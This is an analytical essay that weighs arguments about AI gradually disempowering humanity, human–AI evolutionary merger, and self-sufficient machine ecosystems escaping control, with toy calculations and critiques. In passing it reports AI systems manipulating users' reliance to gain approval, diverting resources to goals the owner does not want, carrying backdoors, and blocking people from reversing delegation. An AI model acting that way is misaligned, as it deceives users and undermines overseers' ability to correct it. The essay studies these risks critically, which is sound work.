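Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, observes that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. Police can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. AI makes it easier to find whatever improves the numbers. People can correct the measures for a while, but as society grows more complex they need AI to make the corrections, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Human reasoning slowly loses its power to steer society, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

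In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Christiano compared mass delegation to AI systems with creating 100 billion employees. Once they do the work, people have no other workforce to turn to, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

Andrew Critch's 2021 story of the "production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, starts with ordinary office software. Companies adopt AI that helps managers make decisions, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can operate without anyone else. They sell people goods so cheaply that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are wrong, they can't live without the companies, which go on to use up resources such as farmland and drinking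 water.

Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up. It ends the same way each time because competition pushes in the same direction. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there whoever is in front and even if someone wanders off for a while. If that is right, reforming one company won't help much.

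But a company could join the production web, automate everything and still spend its profits as its shareholders wish. Automation alone therefore doesn't produce the bad outcome. For that to happen, companies must also stop serving their owners, or the owners' interests must differ from everyone else's.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of the argument:

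1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
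5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The argument concerns institutions' dependence on people as well as people's dependence on AI. A bank that needs clerks has to pay them and can't ignore a strike. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit writes that people's usefulness is most of the reason civilization serves them. This is hard to test, because no large society has functioned without human work. Many states support retired and disabled people who do no paid work, but this doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work mattered, because those people can vote and many have relatives whose work the state needs.

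People get most of their spending money by working. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, so companies have a strong reason to make what people want. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and the power to strike. The change could start early, because people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

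In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, but it might survive if AI systems could pass it to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, and people still did much to spread it.

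A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a lot from oil and has remained a democracy. Its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil, so the effect of new income may depend on the strength of a country's institutions when the income arrives.

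Fixing one institution can put more strain on another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose the clerks at a bank lose their jobs to AI, and the government taxes the bank and pays the clerks an income. They can buy as much as before, but they can no longer strike, and they now rely for income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

### How much capability the argument assumes

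Kulveit and colleagues say that the danger could come from incremental progress, without a sudden leap in capability or AI systems plotting together. They are right that the argument doesn't depend on a single dominant mind. But it does depend on a strong premise about capability, which is that machines become more competitive than people "in almost all societal functions", including companionship and art as well as paid work.

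The argument still assumes less than superhuman general intelligence. Thousands of specialized systems could together do the work people now do in institutions, and they compete on price as well as quality. If clerks catch 80% of fraud for $100,000 a month and an AI system catches 78% for $1,000, a bank may well choose the AI. Some supporters assume much more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, sets the scenario in a world that is moving on to superintelligence.

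The hold-one-fixed test shows that the argument holds only if AI is both capable and integrated. If institutions used AI everywhere but still needed people for work it couldn't do, workers could still strike and governments would still want their taxes. If AI could do every job but nobody adopted it, institutions would need people as much as they do now. A quarter of US businesses use AI, but most of them presumably still need their staff, so that figure doesn't show that disempowerment is under way.

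People might also benefit from AI at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while AI automates some tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. Rising wages therefore wouldn't refute the argument, but they would show that workers hadn't yet lost their bargaining power.

### How fast the balance could shift

Suppose that organizations that delegate their main decisions to AI produce 10% of a country's output, and the rest produce 90%. If the delegating organizations grow by 5% a year and the others by 2%, the ratio between them starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a factor of 1.05/1.02 each year. They are equal after:

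ln 9 / ln(1.05/1.02) ≈ 76 years

| Growth with delegation | Growth without | Years until delegators produce half | Years until they produce 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Never | Never |
| 3% | 2% | 225 | 450 |
| 5% | 2% | 76 | 152 |
| 20% | 2% | 14 | 27 |

Competition pushes institutions to adopt AI, and how quickly they do so depends on how large an advantage AI's capability gives them. If the change took 76 years, US voters could respond in 19 presidential elections, but if it took 14 years, they could respond in only three or four.

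The change might be hard to notice, because the output of organizations that don't delegate would still grow to four and a half times its original size over the 76 years. Their workers could be far richer than their grandparents were, even as these organizations' share of the economy fell from 90% to 50%. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

These growth rates are invented, and the advantage might not last. The calculation also leaves out organizations that switch to AI after seeing others succeed, which would speed up the shift. And share of output doesn't measure influence, because a company can delegate nearly every decision to AI while its owners still choose the company's purpose.

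### Labor's share of income

The share of a country's income that goes to workers is one figure to watch. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026) that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues say labor's share has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, but they use a different measure, so the gap between the two figures doesn't reflect a sudden fall.

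A fall in labor's share of income doesn't prove that AI is responsible, because the share can also fall when companies raise their profit margins or their equipment loses value faster. The evidence for AI's role would be stronger if the share had fallen most in the industries that delegate most to AI, and had started falling only after they began to delegate.

Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. This happens in the main version of a model of the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), where automation also raises output. Government deficits still grow, because most European countries tax labor more heavily than capital. Suppose a country earns 100, of which workers receive 60 and pay 40% tax, while owners receive 40 and pay 20%. The government collects 32. If workers' income falls to 50 and owners' rises to 50, it collects only 30, and 20 of that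 still comes from workers. So in the early stages, a government could have a financial reason to protect jobs, though that reason would weaken if the government learned to tax AI profits effectively.

### Whether ownership and law would protect people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence. He points out that if AI earns no wages, the income goes to the people who own capital, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI does earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Davidson expects power to end up with a small group of owners, executives and officials, which would be bad for everyone else but wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole.

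In the comment *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answers that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it even more. Davidson asks why, since property already depends completely on the state. A defender of the paper replies that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good answer, but it shows that people would be more vulnerable, not that anyone would take their property.

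The same defender argued that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. That is no longer true of Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, although new shareholders missed its earlier growth.

Kulveit also doubts that people who keep formal power will keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how the money is spent. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they feared the same fate. The history is therefore a poor precedent for a gradual and peaceful loss of power, but it does show that rulers can keep their titles after losing most of their power.

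*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to examine when people would remain at least as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people, people need leverage. That leverage can come from what the AI would lose without them or from the harm they could do to it if bargaining failed.

Suppose people need 20% of all resources to live as well as before. If AI would lose 30% of its output without them, it can give them that 20% and still be better off. If it would lose only 10%, it has no reason to give them that much, unless they could also do damage worth more than another 10% of its output. Even when AI has a reason to give people 20%, the two sides might not reach a deal, and an AI that bargains well might give them less.

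Greater capability affects this condition indirectly, if it makes AI less dependent on people or makes the losses they can impose relatively small. Mohseni assumes that it will do both, so the model could be wrong about the future if new tasks for people keep appearing. The model also treats AI as a party with its own goals. Mohseni says that where AI is only a tool, the other party is the people who control it.

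The model gives Davidson's prediction some support. If several groups can each supply what AI needs, they undercut one another and none has any leverage. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the chip supply, could do very well while everyone else loses influence. Mohseni also argues that laws can protect people only if they penalize the AI heavily enough, or if whoever enforces them cares about people.

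### Whether better AI would prevent the loss

AI is "aligned" with someone if it does what that person wants. Davidson argues that aligned AI could warn leaders that they were losing control and help them coordinate. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to agree. Because the loss would be gradual, leaders could respond as problems appeared, with better tools than anyone has now.

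Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship. Davidson wonders why officials in the first case wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. One reply in the thread is that leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Some might, but that doesn't show why nearly all of them would.

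AI that helps one person can harm another. In simulations described in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that inferred and pursued one person's goals disempowered a bystander in 96% of settings. When the assistant instead tried to increase that person's power to act, it disempowered the bystander in 27%. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, so the objective can matter as much as capability. But these were small simulated worlds, and the results provide little evidence of how often this would happen in real institutions.

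Davidson also assumes that people will want truthful AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

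Moderate and severe risks also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may reflect a change in which users give feedback. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. Using Claude well in every conversation doesn't protect a person from losing a job to it.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance on an AI adviser could build up. Each round, a person's reliance partly fades, but the adviser's messages can increase it. If a tenth fades each round and the messages shift to the adviser a fifth of the decisions that the person still makes alone, reliance that starts at 10% rises to 27% after one round and eventually settles at 67%. In one example, an adviser rewarded for approval never tries to build reliance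 in sessions of 15 rounds, but does so in sessions of 16. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough would remove the incentive. The model covers one person who either follows the advice or ignores it, so it leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own.

Markets may correct some failures without anyone noticing them. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements study, Pinter (2026) models AI agents that care partly about their firm's profits and partly about scoring well on a task useless to the firm's owner. When agents divert computing power to the useless task, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which draws the agents back to it. The risk of a disaster that hits all firms weakens this effect because it threatens profits more than the agents' scores. Using plausible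 values suggested by AI models, Pinter finds fairly little diversion for now. But this correction works through lower wages, so it does not preserve workers' influence.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who lose their jobs or autonomy may organize, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better placed than the United States to cushion job losses.

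This is a serious gap in the scenario, but resistance doesn't always work. The machine-breakers, for example, had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help a state predict and shut down unrest, and that countries slow to adopt AI may fall behind. Shutting down unrest this way would require highly capable AI that can replace police and soldiers. Until such AI exists, people who object still have some leverage.

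*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions a different assumption, that society will keep functioning well enough for the process to unfold. A war or financial collapse could cut off investment in AI long before AI replaced most workers. It could also lead frightened governments to hand decisions over to AI faster.

### Safeguards

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. As a first step, they want researchers to track labor's share of income, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Mohseni would also track how much of the labor, chips and power that AI needs still depends on people.

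Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets and tax the revenue it generates. In the growth example, a tax that cut the delegating organizations' growth from 5% to 3% would postpone the halfway point from 76 years to 225. But organizations in a country without the tax would keep growing at 5%, so Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps that need international coordination. The paper on token taxes recommends passing them early, while governments still have a reason to care about workers. Mohseni similarly recommends binding AI to future terms while people can still halt its development.

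Davidson thinks keeping people in charge of decisions could be a grave mistake if aligned AI would make better ones. Waiting is safe only if people will still be able to take back control of decisions once the problem is obvious. A bank could test this on a small scale by having its staff run payments without AI for a day.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for individual citizens, and rules that keep AI's work in law and science understandable. They warn that giving voters more direct power might not help if AI were also shaping what voters wanted. So they also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. This research is needed because society could drift away from what people want even if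 every AI system followed its instructions.

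## Judging arguments about human–AI merger and self-sufficient machines

Gradual disempowerment depends on institutions ceasing to need people. Two evolutionary arguments start from AI's growing integration into society but disagree about whether institutions will stop needing people. In the merger argument, people and AI come to need each other so much that natural selection acts on the pair as one unit. In the self-sufficiency argument, machines learn to do without people and then change the planet to suit themselves. People's growing reliance on AI is consistent with both arguments, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

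### How two microbes became one cell

Your cells descend from a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, which once lived and reproduced separately. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. They have lost most of their genes and can't live alone. When a cell divides, mitochondria pass into both daughter cells, so the partners now reproduce together.

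Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory in 1995, and Szathmáry joined the warning about evolvable AI three decades later. Animals evolved from single cells in this way, and insect colonies from solitary insects. An animal's cells are close relatives, but the complex cell formed from unrelated partners, as a merger between people and AI would. In such cases, it is hard to explain how the partners' reproduction became tied together.

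### The case for merger

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that outside conditions, which he calls a scaffold, can impose joint reproduction on partners that haven't evolved it. One example would be a pond where microbes need surface oxygen and can reach it only by growing in mats around reeds. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate. When one mat sinks, cells from another colonize the empty reed and grow a mat like the one they came from. The mats compete and leave offspring, although no cell has evolved to cooperate.

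A laboratory experiment in the same paper used mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours the researchers discarded half the mixtures and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they picked the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over after 35 rounds. When they picked the mixtures closest to half red and half green, both colors persisted. So an outside rule can make selection act on a pair, even when one partner has an advantage over the other. The experiment doesn't show the bacteria coming to need each other. Rainey relies on mathematical models for that step.

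For people, the scaffold could be a law giving everyone an AI device and requiring parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Rainey considered this kind of transition "imminently realizable" and worried that states or religious groups would tamper with what parents passed on. The introduction to the paper's journal issue, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others.

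In 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg took up the idea again in PNAS. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) quotes their description of a single AI system spread throughout society. The system doesn't copy itself, but competition favors it for its ability to "integrate, persist, and coordinate across human networks". People might supply reproduction and energy, while AI serves as the information hub. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see: AI already influences whom people date and hire, people and AI shape each other, and people increasingly depend on AI for memory and decisions. These are all signs of integration, and we would see them just as clearly if AI always remained a tool.

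Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is more careful about the difference. It describes three routes:

- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Developers keep updating the same systems, and people who work well with them do better. This changes the conditions under which people evolve, but the human–AI combination has no offspring.
- **AI that reproduces by itself.** Independent lineages of AI form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did.
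- **AI that children inherit.** Each child receives an AI system derived from the parents' systems, so the combination passes from one generation to the next.

Current language models are on the route without reproduction, which Rainey says isn't enough for a full transition. A full transition would require the human–AI combinations themselves to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization. These are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, applied to the pair instead of to either partner. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) adds that the paper doesn't predict that a transition will happen.

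### Testing the condition on a household

Suppose a family has used an AI assistant for years. It has information about their health, their finances and how they settle arguments. When the daughter leaves home, she gets a copy of the assistant. Rainey points out that something like this already happens when parents hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions.

The family could be helpless without its assistant and still fail the test. Families also depend on electricity, and children grow up in houses that have it, but nobody thinks that households and the power grid have become one organism. Selection can act on a family and its assistant as a unit only if families with different assistants have different numbers of children because of those assistants, and the children's assistants resemble their parents'.

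The resemblance is hard to maintain, because human generations last decades and AI models last months. If a human generation takes 30 years and the supplier replaces the model every six months, the model changes 60 times before the daughter passes the assistant on. If each replacement preserves 99% of what made this family's assistant different from others, about 55% remains after 60 replacements. If each preserves only 90%, about 0.2% remains, and the grandchildren inherit little more than the supplier's latest product.

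Even if children always inherited their parents' kind of assistant, a kind that led to larger families would spread slowly. Suppose families with that kind average 2.2 children and the rest average 2.0. If 1% of families have it at first, it takes about 48 generations, or more than 1,400 years, to reach half of families. A law penalizing families that refuse the assistant could speed this up, but then the law would be the main cause of the spread.

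Companies are a better candidate. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI held a bank's procedures, records and training methods, the owners could copy it into a new bank, where it would train new staff to work the same way.

| Condition | Household with an assistant | Bank with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations differ | Yes, if assistants learn from their own families | Yes, if each bank's system holds its own procedures |
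| They reproduce | When children set up home with a copy | When owners found a new bank with a copy |
| Offspring resemble parents | Weakly, if suppliers keep replacing the model | Perhaps strongly, if the AI trains the staff |
| Differences affect the number of offspring | No evidence yet | Plausibly, through profits |
| Length of a generation | About 30 years | Perhaps a few years |

A bank that opens more branches is only growing. To reproduce, it would have to found new banks that compete and found further banks of their own. Franchises come close to this without AI, since each new restaurant trains its staff from the same manual. AI might make the copying more faithful, but someone would still need to show that banks with certain AI systems leave more descendants. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*,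 also considers organizations, and says it remains unclear how people and self-copying AI could come under this kind of selection.

### What a merger would mean for people and for capability

Parts that join a larger individual usually lose their independence. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they created AI. In a company of the kind he describes, selection would favor staff who follow the AI's routines. Hochberg is calmer and calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since past transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. But the stability of a larger individual, such as a beehive, isn't evidence that its parts are well off.

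The mitochondrion comparison does imply that people would keep some leverage. A cell that loses its mitochondria loses its main source of energy, and an AI that can't reproduce or power itself without people would need to keep some of them, though not any particular person.

Superhuman capability is irrelevant to whether a merger has happened. Neither of the original microbes was intelligent, and selection among human–AI combinations would favor whatever left more descendants, which might be obedience or large families. Merged companies could become superhuman as a by-product if more capable ones founded more successors, but this claim would need separate evidence. Shi (2026) similarly argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, that even if people and AI became one evolutionary individual, they would need additional organization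 to become one thinking individual.

### Bryson's objection

In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues against talk of "human-AI co-evolution" because people engineer AI, which gives them "a different kind of responsibility" from any they have for true evolution. She also thinks that knowingly building and deploying AI that changes human genes, by changing who has children, is more like engineering than evolving.

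She is right about responsibility. "We are co-evolving with AI" can make a supplier's decision to lock in its customers sound like a natural event that nobody chose. But her objection doesn't show that selection is absent. Doctors who overprescribe antibiotics are responsible for helping resistant bacteria spread, and we still need evolutionary theory to predict the result. Rainey's household example supports her, because the merger there depends on a law that people would have to pass and could repeal. Anyone who forecasts a merger should therefore explain who would set the rules of inheritance and why nobody would change them.

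### Machines that no longer need people

In the theory of substrate-needs convergence, selection favors machines that make the environment better for machines, whatever goals their designers gave them. The "substrate" is the material they are made of. *The Control Problem*, an essay by Remmelt Ellen, presents the theory, which draws on the work of Ellen's mentor, Forrest Landry. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, summarizes it in nine steps without endorsing it. In shorter form:

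1. A system of machines becomes able to maintain itself and make all its own replacement parts.
2. Its parts keep changing as it learns, repairs itself and builds new hardware, with effects it can't fully predict.
3. Parts whose effects help them to last and multiply become more common.
4. No control system can catch and correct all of these changes, so the original goals eventually give way.
5. Machines thrive in conditions that kill living things, and they outcompete them.
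6. The Earth becomes uninhabitable for people and other life.

Instrumental convergence predicts, based on an AI's goals, that capable planners will resist shutdown. The argument about self-sufficient machines doesn't require any part of the system to have goals. For example, a chip factory's control software might happen to tolerate a little more toxic waste, which lets the factory produce more chips. Those chips carry copies of the software to other factories. The pollution spreads because the software that allows it also leads to more machines running that software.

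The theory assumes an extraordinary amount of automation. Machines would have to run the mines, chemical works, power stations and chip factories, and make the machines that repair them. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the claim to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time. A bank's dependence on AI is not evidence of such self-sufficiency, because the AI still depends on people.

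The theory assumes an enormous breadth of practical capability, but it doesn't strictly require superhuman general intelligence. Ellen redefines general AI by self-sufficiency, so a fully automated corporation or economy would count even if each machine in it were no better than a competent worker. An AI that needed technicians to replace its chips would not count, however brilliant it was. Petillo does write about artificial superintelligence, because the theory is meant to hold even for a system that capable.

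Ellen gives a period of "decades to centuries", and Landry estimates that such machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. One reason is that machines can make hardware in days to months, whereas people take decades to raise a child to adulthood. But a chip factory takes years to build, and the system can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. People would also have a long time to notice and fight back. If they tried to shut down the factories, the machines would need the ability to stop them, so capability matters more to the outcome than the definition implies.

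### Whether control has to fail

Critics and defenders agree that the argument depends mainly on the claim about control. Petillo says that proving that claim is beyond the scope of the post, which aims only to show that the theory is plausible.

One objection is that engineers can copy data with almost no errors, and without variation there is nothing to select. Suppose a machine stores three copies of each bit of its goals, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, and the machine uses the majority value. The result is wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, says that combining error-prone processes can produce a much more reliable one once they are below a certain error threshold. He thinks something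 similar might happen with AI.

Ellen replies that correcting errors in bits doesn't correct what the bits do. If someone plants a backdoor in a model through its training data, a perfect copy of the model includes the backdoor. A self-sufficient system also has to keep learning and changing its hardware, so it can't freeze its code as an aircraft manufacturer can. This is a good answer to the claim that error-correcting codes solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem has no solution.

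Control can work without being perfect. Suppose parts that put growth first multiply by 1.5 in each round, and inspections then remove 40% of them. Their number changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it shrinks. If ten new ones also appear in each round, the total settles at 100. If inspections remove only 30%, the factor is 1.05 and the number grows without limit. The break-even point is a removal rate of one third.

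Ellen answers that inspections leave behind the variants that escape detection, as imperfect cleanups did with self-copying programs. But parts that make the Earth uninhabitable must eventually have large effects, and a system could look for those effects without tracing every cause. Ellen says that the system could measure and control temperature and pressure locally, but that its parts would need countless other conditions, and it couldn't stop selection from bringing those about. Even so, a system that cared about people could monitor their health. The theory would have to show that the damage is always irreversible by the time anyone falls ill.

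In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic says the theory seems to require an "incompetent superintelligence", one that puts too little effort into monitoring itself. Another points out that people already run complex systems with very low failure rates, and expects a more intelligent operator to do better. A defender cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight despite all the inspections meant to prevent it. That incident shows that control sometimes fails, but not that failures must build up until nobody can recover, and flying has become much safer overall.

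Over a long time span, losing control for good becomes nearly certain unless the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 every year, the total reaches 39% over 500 years and more than 99% over 5,000. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls by 1% each year as safeguards improve, the total never reaches 10%. Defenders of the argument expect the yearly risk to rise, because a more intelligent system has more parts and many more ways for them to interact. Critics expect it to fall, because intelligence also improves safeguards. Neither side has measurements from anything like a self-sufficient machine economy.

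### Whether machines could restrain themselves

A system might also choose not to expand. The usual example is India's cows. Most Hindus don't eat beef, although they could, and the custom has lasted a very long time. An AI civilization might protect living things in the same way.

Defenders of the theory reply that people and cows need nearly the same environment and can benefit each other, which wouldn't be true of people and self-sufficient machines. They add that restraint would have to be almost universal. If 1% of the machines ignored it and doubled in number every ten years while the rest stayed constant, they would be the majority after about 66 years. This is a serious problem for restraint by custom alone, but the other 99% could stop the rule-breakers while they were few. Restraint with enforcement is another form of control, so the objection still depends on whether control must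 fail.

Petillo notes that people have a reason to protect the environment, since they die if they destroy it, and that machines would lack this reason. Machines could in principle be built to depend on the environment too. *The convergent dynamic we missed* considers systems made of soft organic material like ours and replies that they would no longer be artificial or have the general abilities people expect of AI. This reply protects the theory partly by definition, and it doesn't rule out a mixed economy in which machines still need living things for some essential job.

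Another commenter asks why an AI that cared about people wouldn't discover the argument and shut itself down before its goals changed. A defender answers that it might have other goals by then, or might never have cared about people. The first possibility depends on how quickly the AI's goals drift. A defender who relies on the second gives up the theory's most distinctive claim, that even a well-designed AI would become lethal.

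The merger and self-sufficiency arguments make different predictions about how much human work AI will need to keep running, which researchers could measure. If people remained essential to making chips, supplying power and repairing machines, a merger would still be possible and substrate-needs convergence could not begin. If that work fell towards zero, people would lose even the role that mitochondria have in a cell, which relies on them for energy.
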